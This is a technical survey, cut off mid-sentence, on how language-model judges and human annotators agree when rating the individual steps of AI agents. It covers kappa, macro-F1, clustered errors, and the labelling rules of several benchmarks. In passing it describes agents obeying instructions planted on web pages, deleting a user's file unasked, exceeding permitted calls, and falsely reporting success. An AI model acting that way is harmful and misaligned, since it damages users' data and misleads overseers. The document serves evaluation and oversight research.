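# Agreement between language-model judges and human annotators on the individual actions of AI agents

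## Per-step ratings and the measures of agreement

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as calling tools, clicking through web pages or editing files, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. At a support desk, for example, a customer might write that headphones arrived broken and ask for a refund. The agent looks up the customer and the order, reads the refund policy, confirms that the order is eligible, issues the refund and replies. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a test around a similar support desk. In one of the test's faults, which is easy to miss, the agent skips the eligibility check but still refunds the right amount and sends the customer exactly the same reply as it would have after a proper check.

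A trajectory is the full record of such a run: the request, every action, everything the environment returned, and the final message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent writes that a flight is booked, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A step is one unit of the trajectory, but studies define that unit differently. Mohammadi counts a thought, the tool call after it and the resulting observation as one step. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) count each message from the agent as a step in *AgentProcessBench*, a collection of human-labelled tool-use runs.

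A judge is a second language model that rates the trajectory, either as a whole or step by step. In the faulty refund run, a step-by-step judge should rate the three lookups as correct and the refund as wrong, while a judge that reads only the request and the reply would find no error.

People can also rate steps, but slowly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that annotators for *OSWorld-Pro*, an NVIDIA benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, spent 5 to 20 hours on a single task and more than 5,000 person-hours on the whole collection. Language-model judges need far less human labor, but their quality depends on how often they give a step the same label a careful person would.

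### What per-step ratings are for

Most developers want per-step ratings for diagnosis, because a pass or fail at the end of a run does not show where the run went wrong. Wang and colleagues describe two agents on a long task, one stuck at the first subgoal and the other at the ninth. Both score zero because neither produces the final file. OpenAI offers developers a trace-grading tool to find where an agent did well and where it made mistakes.

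Per-step ratings are also used in training. If the only reward comes at the end of a run, every step gets the same credit or blame, so pointless steps in a successful run are rewarded as much as useful ones. Rating each step makes the credit more precise. A model that supplies these ratings during training is called a process reward model.

Step ratings also help to choose among several attempts at one task. Fan and colleagues tested this with eight runs per question on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the rater, taking the first run that the rater predicted would succeed gave correct answers to 56.6% of questions. Using the step ratings to choose among the runs predicted to succeed raised this to 64.2%. Step ratings improved accuracy with all five raters, by between 1.9 and 15 percentage points. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which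 suggests a set of 53 questions, so the smallest gain is probably one question.

Step ratings can also show whether an agent keeps to its task. *ScopeBench* (2026) has a judge flag calls that go beyond what the agent was allowed to do, and compares those flags with the marks of five human annotators. Wang and colleagues used step labels to find runs in which Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but sometimes took more than 50 steps that served none of them.

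These uses need different kinds of agreement. A developer hunting for a bug can tolerate a judge that points one step too late, but a judge that approves most bad steps does real damage in training, because training then rewards those steps. This is the main reason the literature has several measures of agreement.

### The formulas

Suppose that a human and a judge have each labelled the same $N$ steps. Write $h_i$ for the human label on step $i$ and $m_i$ for the judge's. Raw agreement is the share of steps on which the two match:

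$$p_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[h_i = m_i]$$

Two raters who never looked at the steps would still match some of the time. If both say "correct" nine times in ten, they will coincide on that label about 81% of the time by luck alone. Cohen's kappa subtracts this. Let $p^h_k$ be the share of steps to which the human gives label $k$, and $p^m_k$ the judge's share. Then

$$p_e = \sum_k p^h_k\, p^m_k, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

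The numerator of kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the two raters agreed only as often as expected by chance, given how often each used each label.

Macro-F1 starts from the individual labels. For label $k$, precision is the share of the judge's uses of $k$ that the human confirms, and recall is the share of the human's uses of $k$ that the judge matched. F1 is their harmonic mean. With $n_{kk}$ for the number of steps that both call $k$, and $n^h_k$ and $n^m_k$ for the number that each calls $k$, it reduces to a simple fraction:

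$$F1_k = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}_k \cdot \text{recall}_k}{\text{precision}_k + \text{recall}_k} = \frac{2\,n_{kk}}{n^h_k + n^m_k}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k$$

Averaging over the $K$ labels gives a label with 15 steps the same weight as one with 85. Swapping the human and judge labels does not change the fraction. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calls this fraction percent positive agreement and recommends it to analysts who would rather not treat the human label as the truth.

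Fan and colleagues use two further measures, which do treat the human label as the truth. Step accuracy pools all the agent's steps from all trajectories:

$$\text{StepAcc} = \frac{\text{steps on which the judge matches the reference label}}{\text{all steps}}$$

Arithmetically this is raw agreement under another name. Because of the pooling, a run of 30 steps has ten times the influence of a run of 3. First-error accuracy counts trajectories instead. Let $f^h_t$ be the position of the first step in trajectory $t$ that the reference marks as wrong, $f^m_t$ the position of the first step that the judge marks as wrong, and let both equal "none" where there is no such step. Over $T$ trajectories,

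$$\text{FirstErrAcc} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f^h_t = f^m_t]$$

A judge's step-by-step agreement with a human can differ greatly from its accuracy in finding the first error. Suppose the human marks step 4 of a ten-step run as the first mistake and, under a rule that carries errors forward, marks steps 5 to 10 as wrong too. A judge that marks only steps 5 to 10 as wrong agrees with the human on nine of the ten steps but misidentifies the first error. A judge that marks only step 4 as wrong finds the first error but agrees on only four steps.

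In work on failure attribution, where the task is to identify the one step that caused a run to fail, "step-level accuracy" means the share of runs in which the method picks the right step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the term this way. Despite its name, this measure is much closer to first-error accuracy than to step accuracy. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measures agreement on the exact step, within one step and within three steps. The looser measures suit a developer who only needs to know where to start reading.

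Cohen's kappa handles exactly two raters. Researchers use Fleiss' kappa when several raters assign unordered labels and every item has the same number of ratings. They use Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing or when the labels have an order, as "harmful, neutral, correct" arguably do. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) sets out these choices for medicine, where raters have disagreed about images for decades.

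### A worked example with skewed labels

In a hypothetical example, humans and a judge label 100 steps as feasible or infeasible, where "infeasible" means that the agent attempted something the environment did not allow, such as choosing a menu entry that does not exist. The humans label 15 steps infeasible. The judge labels 5 infeasible, 4 of which the humans also labeled infeasible.

| | Judge: infeasible | Judge: feasible | Total |
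|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: infeasible | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Humans: feasible | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (4 + 84)/100, or 88%.

Kappa corrects the observed agreement, 0.88, for the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both raters would say "infeasible" on 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 of the steps and "feasible" on 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075, for a total of 0.815. So κ = (0.88 − 0.815)/(1 − 0.815) = 0.065/0.185, or about 0.35.

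The F1 score on "infeasible" is 2 × 4/(15 + 5) = 0.40, with a precision of 80% but a recall of only 27%. The F1 score on "feasible" is 2 × 84/(85 + 95) = 0.93. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.67.

The three measures use the same 100 pairs of labels but differ in whether they correct for chance and how they weight the steps. Raw agreement counts every match equally, with no correction for chance, so the 84 easy steps make up almost all of it. Kappa measures agreement above 81.5%, the level expected by chance given the label frequencies, and the judge covers about a third of the distance from there to 100%. Macro-F1 does not correct for chance either, but it gives the 15 infeasible steps half of the total weight, and the judge did poorly on those steps.

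Comparing the judge with one that always answers "feasible" shows that the 88% agreement makes the original judge look better than it is. The table below adds the always-"feasible" judge and a case with the same number of disagreements, 12, spread evenly over labels that split 50/50. The last column is Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa discussed below.

| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 | AC1 |
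|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 88% | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| A judge that always answers "feasible" | 85% | 0 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 12 disagreements, labels split 50/50 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

When labels are skewed, a judge that gives every step the more common label can reach 85% raw agreement with human annotators, only three points below a judge that assesses each step and reaches 88%, but its kappa is zero. An agreement of 88% corresponds to a mediocre kappa when labels are skewed and a respectable one when they are balanced.

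Skew of this size is common. Wang and colleagues found that humans used the infeasible label 15.3% of the time, while their strongest judge used it 5.1% of the time. The skew also changes from one batch of runs to the next. Fan and colleagues' human annotators labelled 91.8% of steps correct in successful runs on BFCL, a test of function calling, but only 27.1% in failed GAIA runs. A judge that approved every step would therefore have a step accuracy of about 92% on the first batch and 27% on the second. Precision also depends on the share of faulty runs. Mohammadi's set contains 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, and the judge that reads only the request and reply has a precision of about 85% on it, going by its published rates. Mohammadi calculates that the same judge's precision would be 9% if faults made up 5% of traffic.

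Kappa has its critics. When one label dominates, chance agreement is so high that a handful of disagreements can drag kappa to the floor, and statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 0.842 and kappa was 0.042. They recommend AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that keeps it at or below one half, and which came to 0.881 on the same data. (An AC1 above the raw agreement looks impossible. The likely explanation is that 0.842 is the share of trials on which all three evaluators concurred, 48 of 57, while the agreement between pairs of evaluators works out at about 0.895.)

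For rating agent steps, though, the case for AC1 looks weak. One of the three evaluators never used the "community" label, and the counts imply that at most one trial got that label from two people. The evaluators agreed on the common category but hardly at all on the rare one, which is roughly what a kappa near zero means. Similarly, a judge that never flags anything gets an AC1 of 0.83 in the table. Anyone using a judge to catch bad steps needs a measure that drops sharply in that case, as kappa and macro-F1 both do.

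Kappa's main weakness is that it is hard to compare across studies, because it depends on how common each label is. Geijer and colleagues therefore warn against ranking kappas from different studies except in broad terms, and they suggest reporting more than one measure. Two equally good judges may have kappas of 0.35 on one benchmark and 0.50 on another because the benchmarks contain different mixtures of steps. The full table of counts is the most useful thing a study can publish, since every figure above except first-error accuracy can be calculated from it.

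### Steps from one trajectory are not independent

All of these figures are estimates from a sample, and for rare labels they are more uncertain than the number of steps suggests. In the example, recall is calculated from only the 15 infeasible steps. The judge identified 4 of them, and the 95% Wilson interval for its recall, a standard choice that works well in small samples, runs from about 11% to 52%. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 80% to within ten points either way takes about 60 steps that humans have labelled positive, which at 15% prevalence means labelling about 400 steps.

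Even that wrongly assumes that each step is independent evidence. Suppose that the 100 steps come from ten trajectories of ten steps, and that most of the 15 infeasible ones come from a single run in which the agent kept looking for a menu entry that did not exist. If the judge wrongly treats the entry as present, it will mislabel all of those steps for the same reason. The eleven misses in the table may therefore come from only one or two mistakes. Labelling rules can make the steps even more dependent on each other. If a rule carries errors forward, a disagreement about step 4 becomes a disagreement about every step that depends on it.

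Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for the cost. If each cluster (here, each trajectory) contains $B$ observations, and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, then clustering multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect,

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(B - 1)$$

Anglin, who writes about texts by the same author, uses a ρ of about 0.1 in simulations. With that value and ten steps per trajectory, the design effect is 1.9, so the 100 steps are worth about 53 independent ones, and the margin around the 88% grows from 6.4 to 8.8 points. For the same number of steps, longer trajectories reduce the effective sample size further. *AgentProcessBench* has 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories, which would be worth about 4,900 independent steps at ρ = 0.1. *OSWorld-Pro* has 67,264 labels, nearly eight times as many, but they come from only 305 tasks and would be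 worth about 2,900 at the same ρ. The value 0.1 is an assumption, and the true figure for judges of agent steps could well be higher, because one misunderstanding often runs through a whole trajectory.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic to the statistics of model testing, gives a version that needs no guess at ρ. Let $s_{i,c}$ be 1 if judge and human agree on step $i$ of trajectory $c$ and 0 if they do not, with mean $\bar{s}$ over $n$ steps. Then

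$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{i' \neq i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{i',c} - \bar{s})}$$

where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error. The added sum is large when steps in the same trajectory tend to succeed or fail together and near zero when they do not. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests with grouped questions. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a factor of three. On RACE-H the factor was only 1.1. So the correction can be trivial or decisive, and nobody can tell which without computing it.

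That formula works for averages such as step accuracy. Kappa and macro-F1 are not averages over steps, and for them the practical method is the bootstrap, with trajectories as the thing to resample:

1. From the $T$ trajectories, draw $T$ at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and some not at all.
2. Keep every step of each drawn trajectory, and compute the measure on the result.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

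Drawing single steps instead of whole trajectories would break up the runs and give an interval that is too narrow. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a study of trust in agents over long tasks, draws whole trajectories in 1,000 rounds because steps within a trajectory are correlated in time.

The method can fail when there are few trajectories. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per author and fewer than 20 authors, 95% intervals from resampling whole authors contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Also resampling the texts within each drawn author and adding one artificial author with one success and one failure raised coverage to about 95% at 20 authors. With about three texts per author, resampling whole authors was adequate once the artificial author was added. A study with 15 long trajectories falls in the range where coverage was too low, even if it has thousands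 of steps.

The trajectory is sometimes too small a unit to resample. Fan and colleagues collected one run from each of five agents on each of 200 tasks. A confusing task can mislead a judge in all five runs, so resampling tasks is safer. The same is true for first-error accuracy, which has one observation per trajectory. This avoids correlation between steps, but observations from the same task can still be correlated.

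Comparing two judges is easier when both have rated the same trajectories. Trajectories that are easy for one judge are mostly easy for the other, and Miller shows that taking the difference item by item cancels this shared variation. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference can fall by as much as half. The bootstrap version uses the same draw of trajectories for both judges and records the gap between their scores each time. Two judges may differ clearly in this comparison even if their separate intervals overlap.

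## The rules that decide what counts as a good step

A judge and a human can agree on what happened in a step and still label it differently. For example, an agent might open the correct web address, only for the page to time out. The attempt was sensible and served the user's request, but it achieved nothing. Whether it was a good step depends on which of those facts the label should record, and benchmarks differ on that. Fan and colleagues ask whether each step moved the task forward. Wang and colleagues ask four questions about each step, including whether progress was possible. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, ask only whether the action belonged to the user's task, even if it was clumsy. High agreement under one rule is therefore weak evidence of high agreement under another.

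### AgentProcessBench: correct, neutral or harmful

In *AgentProcessBench*, annotators give each of the agent's messages one of three labels. They don't label user messages or tool output, and use them only as evidence.

- A step gets +1 if it is factually correct and clearly advances the task. Examples are calling the right tool, reading its output correctly, supplying a fact that narrows the problem, or noticing an earlier mistake and fixing it.
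- A step gets 0 if it is reasonable but changes little, such as a request to a valid address that returns a 404 error, or a restated plan with no new insight.
- A step gets −1 if it is factually wrong or counterproductive. This covers misread tool output, invented evidence, breaches of policy, and repeated failures with no change of approach.

Fan and colleagues included the neutral label because an agent often has to find the limits of its environment by trial and error, and they did not want to penalise exploration that the task requires.

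The choice between 0 and −1 depends on the preceding steps. A call that times out usually gets 0 the first time, but typically gets −1 if the agent keeps repeating it unchanged. The judges' prompt also contains some special cases. A greeting from the agent at the start of the conversation gets +1, as does a step that carries out a specific user request, even if it departs from the overall objective. Certain format lapses, such as writing to the user in the same message as a tool call, carry no penalty. These conventions are somewhat arbitrary, and a judge without them would agree less often with human annotators, even on steps it interpreted correctly.

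*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) uses nearly identical definitions for its human-labelled steps and the same rule for carrying errors forward.

### Error propagation and hindsight

Under that error-propagation rule, once an agent makes a mistake, annotators also give −1 to every later step that depends on it. If an agent picks the wrong hotel and then fills in the booking form flawlessly, the form-filling steps still get −1. The penalty stops when the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a new subtask that does not depend on it. Fan and colleagues adopted the rule to make labelling less ambiguous and to avoid giving credit for competent work that builds on a mistake.

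The rule is worded more broadly in the judges' prompt. Judges should give −1 to all later steps "in the same workflow", unless the agent acknowledges and corrects the mistake or a later step stops relying on it and resumes progress. Suppose an agent misreads a flight price and then searches for a hotel for the same trip. The search does not depend on the price, so a human following the published rule would not penalise it. A judge might penalise it because the flight and hotel arguably belong to one workflow, although the exception for steps that no longer rely on the mistake should prevent this.

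Under the prompt, judges must also assess each step without hindsight, using only the information available up to that point. Fan and colleagues describe no such rule for the human annotators, who could consult official solutions.

Propagation and the ban on hindsight are compatible when the agent could have seen its mistake at the time. If a page lists a price of $240 and the agent writes down $180, that step was wrong when the agent took it, and so was everything built on it. The two rules can conflict when only later evidence exposes the mistake. Suppose that at step 3 an agent takes a company's founding date from an apparently reliable page, relies on it through step 7, and at step 8 finds an official record with a different date. Step 3 was good given the information available at the time, so there is no error to carry forward and steps 3 to 7 can all get +1. An annotator who knows the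 correct date may instead mark step 3 as a factual error and steps 4 to 7 as its consequences, which changes all five labels.

A judge can follow both instructions by carrying forward only mistakes that were already mistakes on the evidence available at the time. But the prompt makes one exception. It lets a judge give 0 to a false statement if nothing later relies on it, which the judge can only know by reading ahead. Neutral steps raise the same problem more generally. Fan and colleagues observe that the value of such a step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or does not use the evidence it retrieved.

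Where a mistake begins can also be unclear. In *AgentAtlas* (2026), which covers several kinds of agent evaluation, the reference label marks the critical step, meaning the first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error. Models scored much better when a prediction one step away also counted as correct, possibly because some models mark the observation in which the error surfaces instead of the decision that caused it. Because the error must be unrecoverable, a mistake that the agent repairs two steps later would not be the critical step in *AgentAtlas*, although it is a first error in *AgentProcessBench*.

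Fan and colleagues also tested whether propagation helps with the choice among eight GAIA runs described earlier. They repeated the selection with raters that judged each step without penalizing it for earlier mistakes. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, and its last column converts the change into a number of questions, assuming a set of 53.

| Rater | With propagation | Without propagation | Change in questions |
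|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% | −7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% | −3 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that propagation helps when the rater can reliably recognise a chain of errors. This is plausible, because a rater that finds the true first error will mark down every run that went wrong early, but one that wrongly flags a good step will also mark down the rest of a good run.

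The evidence is thin. Changes of two or three questions could easily be noise. The drop of seven is more convincing, but how convincing depends on how many questions moved in each direction. If removing the rule lost seven questions and gained none, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.016. If it lost nine and gained two, the p-value is about 0.07. Without propagation, all three raters got 27 or 28 questions right, so most of the difference between them appeared only when the rule was in force. The experiment also measures how useful the ratings are for selection, not whether judges agree better with humans under one rule or the other.

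Other researchers have deliberately chosen the opposite rule and penalize an error only once. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system that scores a whole run against a list of criteria. They found that when criteria depended on one another, an agent lost points several times for a single early error, so they write criteria that an agent can pass or fail separately. The process score is points earned divided by points available on the criteria that apply. For example, if a shopping task has four equally weighted criteria and the agent chooses the wrong size but handles the other three correctly, it scores 75%. It could score 0% if the wrong size also counted against everything that followed.

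Rosset and colleagues also deduct nothing for obstacles outside the agent's control, such as an out-of-stock product or a login wall when the agent has no credentials. They do deduct points for avoidable failures, including giving up after one attempt. This design seems better for a developer counting distinct faults, because it counts each fault once. The case for propagating errors to later steps is stronger when training on single steps, since rewarding every well-executed action would also reward an agent for efficiently completing the wrong purchase.

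### OSWorld-Pro: four dependent questions

Wang and colleagues divide each computer task into subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Annotators answer four questions about every step, and each answer constrains the next.

| Field | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Which subgoal or subgoals is the agent working toward? | "None" if the step is unrelated to all of them |
| Feasible | Could the agent complete the subgoal here if it went on to act appropriately? | "No" if there is no target |
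| Progressed | Did the step observably advance the subgoal? | "No" if there is no target or the subgoal is infeasible |
| Completed | Did this step fully achieve the subgoal for the first time? | "No" if there is no target or the subgoal is infeasible |

In the guidelines' example, an agent has to add a slide to the end of a presentation. Clicking "New Slide" targets that subgoal. The subgoal is feasible if the application and the file allow a new slide. The click counts as progress if it creates the slide or moves the agent closer to creating it. It counts as completion only if the required slide then fully exists.

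A step must change the state of the task to count as progress, so checking generally does not count. If the agent has saved a file and opens the folder to confirm it is there, the annotator marks that step "no progress". A check does count if it affects what should happen next, for instance by revealing that the previous approach was wrong. Closing menus and windows after finishing a subgoal is still labelled as targeting that subgoal, but not as completing it again.

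Because of the defaults, "infeasible" can mean either that something in the environment blocks the subgoal or that the step served no subgoal. A judge and a human can therefore disagree about feasibility even when neither sees a fault in the software. The second meaning may be rare in practice, because the shares of steps that Wang and colleagues report as targeting one, two, three and four subgoals add up to 100%.

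Even with written definitions, two of the fields leave room for judgement. Wang and colleagues give the example of a subgoal that may look infeasible until the agent finds the menu option it needs in an unopened submenu. Progress can be just as hard to judge. If an agent edits code to add a feature and introduces a bug, people can reasonably disagree about whether the edit is progress.

If an agent restarts or changes its method, annotators mark completion only in the final attempt, so they have to know how the run ended before they can label the earlier attempts.

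Wang and colleagues compare feasibility labels only where the judge identified the targeted subgoals correctly, progress labels only where it got feasibility right, and completion labels only where it got progress right. An early mistake about a step therefore removes the later comparisons for that step instead of adding further errors. This is fair to the judge, but the completion score covers only steps on which the judge had already answered three questions correctly, and those steps are probably easier than average.

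The judges also receive fewer rules than the annotators. The published template for the final judge prompt requires all four fields and explains which subgoals a step may target, but it omits the definitions of feasibility and progress and the rule about checks. It also instructs the judge to name at least one subgoal for each step where possible, whereas annotators should choose "None" for an unrelated step. Some of the disagreement on this benchmark may therefore come from these differences in instructions rather than an inability to understand the screen.

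### MisActBench: on task or off task

Ning and colleagues built *MisActBench* to test whether a model can spot an action that departs from what the user wanted before the agent carries it out. An action is aligned if it meets three conditions. It must serve the user's instruction and not some other instruction that the agent met along the way, it must have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and a reasonable person must be able to see it as a direct or indirect contribution to the task. Misaligned actions fall into three categories:

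- Malicious instruction following means that the agent obeys a deceptive instruction in its environment, such as text planted on a web page. Clicking an unrelated advertisement because a pop-up invited the click belongs here, even if the click does no damage.
- Harmful unintended behavior means that the agent causes harm through its own error, with no attacker involved. It might expose private information, corrupt data or disrupt a service.
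- Other task-irrelevant behavior means that the agent does something harmless but unrelated to the task, such as opening an application that the task does not need.

Of the 2,264 labelled actions, 1,000 are misaligned, with 562 in the first category, 210 in the second and 228 in the third. This mixture reflects the benchmark's design. Misaligned actions rarely arise spontaneously, so Ning and colleagues kept runs in which an attack had succeeded and inserted harmful detours into ordinary runs. In one run with an inserted detour, the agent correctly extracts a video's subtitles to a separate file, as the user wanted, and then deletes the original video to tidy up.

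Inefficient, exploratory and unsuccessful actions count as aligned if they are genuine attempts to help. The guidelines explicitly include final checks, actions with no effect and attempts to recover from errors, and they ask annotators to prefer "aligned" when unsure. Before the main labelling, one annotator removed uninformative steps such as waiting and clicking on empty areas. Many steps that would get 0 in *AgentProcessBench* therefore either count as aligned or were removed from this benchmark.

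The timing also differs slightly. A model has to judge an action before it runs, but the annotation tool also showed the human annotators the screen immediately afterwards. If a harmless-looking click deleted a file, the annotators could see the result, while the model had to predict it.

The choice of rule matters for safety, as the deleted video shows. The deletion counts as harmful unintended behavior in *MisActBench* and would almost certainly get −1 in *AgentProcessBench*. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the annotator would record no progress and no completion, the same answers a pointless but harmless click would get.

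### One trajectory under all three rules

The table applies each rule to the same invented example. An office manager asks an agent to open a supplier's page for a certain printer, enter the price of a new one in cell B2 of a budget spreadsheet, and save the file. The page lists the printer at $240 new and $180 refurbished. For *OSWorld-Pro*, the subgoals are (1) to open the product page, (2) to enter the price and (3) to save the spreadsheet. The labels follow the most natural reading of each rule, although some are debatable.

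| Step | AgentProcessBench | OSWorld-Pro: subgoal | Feasible | Progressed | Completed | MisActBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the correct address, but the page times out | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | No | Aligned |
| 2. Reaches the page through the supplier's search box | +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Aligned |
| 3. Notes $180 as the price of a new printer and opens the spreadsheet | −1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Aligned |
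| 4. Types 180 in cell B2 | −1 | 2 | Yes | No | No | Aligned |
| 5. Saves the spreadsheet | −1 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Aligned |
| 6. Reopens the file, sees 180 in B2 and reports success | −1 | 3 | Yes | No | No | Aligned |

Only step 2 counts as a success under every rule. The failed page load counts as neutral in *AgentProcessBench*, as no progress in *OSWorld-Pro*, and as aligned in *MisActBench* because it was a sensible attempt.

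The benchmarks differ most on step 3, where the agent misreads the page. *AgentProcessBench* gives the step −1 because of the misreading. *OSWorld-Pro* counts it as progress because the spreadsheet is now visibly open, and the agent needs it open to enter any price. *MisActBench* still counts it as aligned because the agent made an honest mistake while trying to do what the user asked.

At step 4 the agent builds on the misreading. The error propagation rule gives the step a −1, even though the agent typed exactly the figure it had noted. The *OSWorld-Pro* label is less certain, since filling the right cell with the wrong number resembles writing code with a bug, and some annotators would call it progress. Steps 4 and 5 are also hard to label under *MisActBench*. An annotator could regard a false figure in someone's budget as corrupted data and choose harmful unintended behavior, but the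 preference for "aligned" in doubtful cases favors that label instead.

*OSWorld-Pro* gives full marks for saving the file because saving is a separate subgoal and the agent completed it. *AgentProcessBench* penalises the same step because it preserves the wrong price. In the final check, the agent compares the spreadsheet with its own earlier note without returning to the supplier's page, so the check adds no new information and the agent falsely reports success.

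If each label is reduced to acceptable or unacceptable, with 0 counted as acceptable, a judge that perfectly reproduced the *MisActBench* labels would match *AgentProcessBench* on only two of the six steps, even though it had misunderstood nothing in the run.

The rules differ in another way when the final check catches the error. Suppose that at step 6 the agent returns to the product page and finds the $240 price, then corrects the cell at step 7. In *AgentProcessBench* both steps could earn +1, and the correction ends the chain of penalties. In *MisActBench* both are aligned. In *OSWorld-Pro* the check now counts as progress if it targets a subgoal, because it changes what the agent does next. But annotators may assign a step only to the previous step's last subgoal or the subgoal after that, and the agent has already moved from entering the price (subgoal 2) to saving the file. Taken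 literally, this rule leaves no way to record the return to subgoal 2, although the guidelines elsewhere allow for restarts.

### The effect of propagation on scores

One misread price produced four −1 labels in the example, and a judge that missed it would be wrong about all four steps. The effect grows with the length of the run. Suppose that in a ten-step run, steps 1 to 3 are correct, the human marks step 4 as the first error, and the agent never recovers, so steps 4 to 10 are all −1. The table compares three judges under this rule and under one that gives −1 only to the original mistake.

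| Judge | Step accuracy with propagation | Step accuracy without propagation | First error correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the error at step 4 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Places the error at step 6 | 80% | 80% | No |
| Finds no error | 30% | 90% | No |

A judge that places the error at step 6 gets two steps wrong and receives no credit for first-error accuracy. A judge that misses the error gets seven steps wrong with propagation but only one without it. Without propagation, a judge that misses the error therefore scores higher on step accuracy than one that flags it two steps late. Propagation reverses that order, which is a good argument for using it when the purpose is to catch failures.

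Suppose a run has $n$ steps, and the human and the judge each mark every step from the first error onward as wrong. If the human places the first error at step $f$ and the judge places it at step $g$, they disagree on $|f - g|$ steps. If the judge finds no error, they disagree on $n - f + 1$ steps. A judge that misses an error at step 4 of a 30-step run therefore disagrees with the human on 27 steps, while one that misses an error at the last step disagrees on only one. A few early errors in long runs can thus affect a benchmark's step accuracy more than many late ones.

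Disagreement about whether the agent recovered from a mistake also lowers step-level agreement. If the human decides that the agent corrected its mistake at step 7 of the ten-step run and the judge does not, they disagree on steps 7 to 10. First-error accuracy does not change, because both still place the first error at step 4.

In ten runs of ten steps, each with its first error at step 4 and no recovery, a judge that always detects the error two steps late would have a step accuracy of 80% but a first-error accuracy of zero. A judge that is exactly right in seven runs and misses the error completely in the other three would have a step accuracy of 79% and a first-error accuracy of 70%. The first judge is more useful for raising an alarm about a run, since it detects an error every time, while the second is more useful for finding the cause.

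Propagation also changes how agents compare. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the smallest of their five agents, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. They attribute this to its tendency to stop early on difficult tasks, before more errors could accumulate. An agent that makes a mistake at step 4 and stops there has 75% correct steps, but if it continues to step 10 without recovering, it has 30%.

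## How far human annotators agree with one another, and why they differ

Two people who apply the same written rule to the same step sometimes label it differently. This limits what a judge's score can mean, because a judge that reads every step correctly will still appear wrong wherever the human label is wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG*, a study of how to find the mistake that made a run fail, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) conclude from their own annotation that people find it hard to spot wrong steps in long trajectories. On the three benchmarks described in the last section, however, annotators agreed on about 90% of steps or more. Most of this difference seems to come from what the annotators had to decide, which runs they saw and how much help they had.

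### Agreement on the three benchmarks

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan and colleagues had two experts label each trajectory independently. The experts had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year of experience with language models, and they had completed a tutorial and passed a test. They chose the same label, out of three, on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. These figures imply that chance agreement would be about 53%, and that the experts closed about three-quarters of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

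Ning and colleagues had three annotators label each action in *MisActBench* as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, and settled differences by majority vote. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84. They don't report raw agreement, but the mix of final labels suggests that two annotators chose the same label on about 90% of actions if the kappa covers all four labels, or about 92% if it covers only aligned against misaligned. Both estimates are close to the raw agreement on *AgentProcessBench*, so part of the difference in kappa between the two benchmarks comes from their different mixes of labels.

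In *OSWorld-Pro*, one annotator labels the whole run, and a more experienced reviewer also labels it without seeing the annotator's work. Wang and colleagues compare the two sets of labels on each of the four questions.

| Question about the step | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4% | 99% |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6% | 96% |
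| Did the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1% | 94% |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6% | 99% |

The last column is an estimate from the published label frequencies. It assumes that the kappas cover all steps and that both people used each label equally often. Under the second assumption, kappa and macro-F1 carry the same information for a yes/no label:

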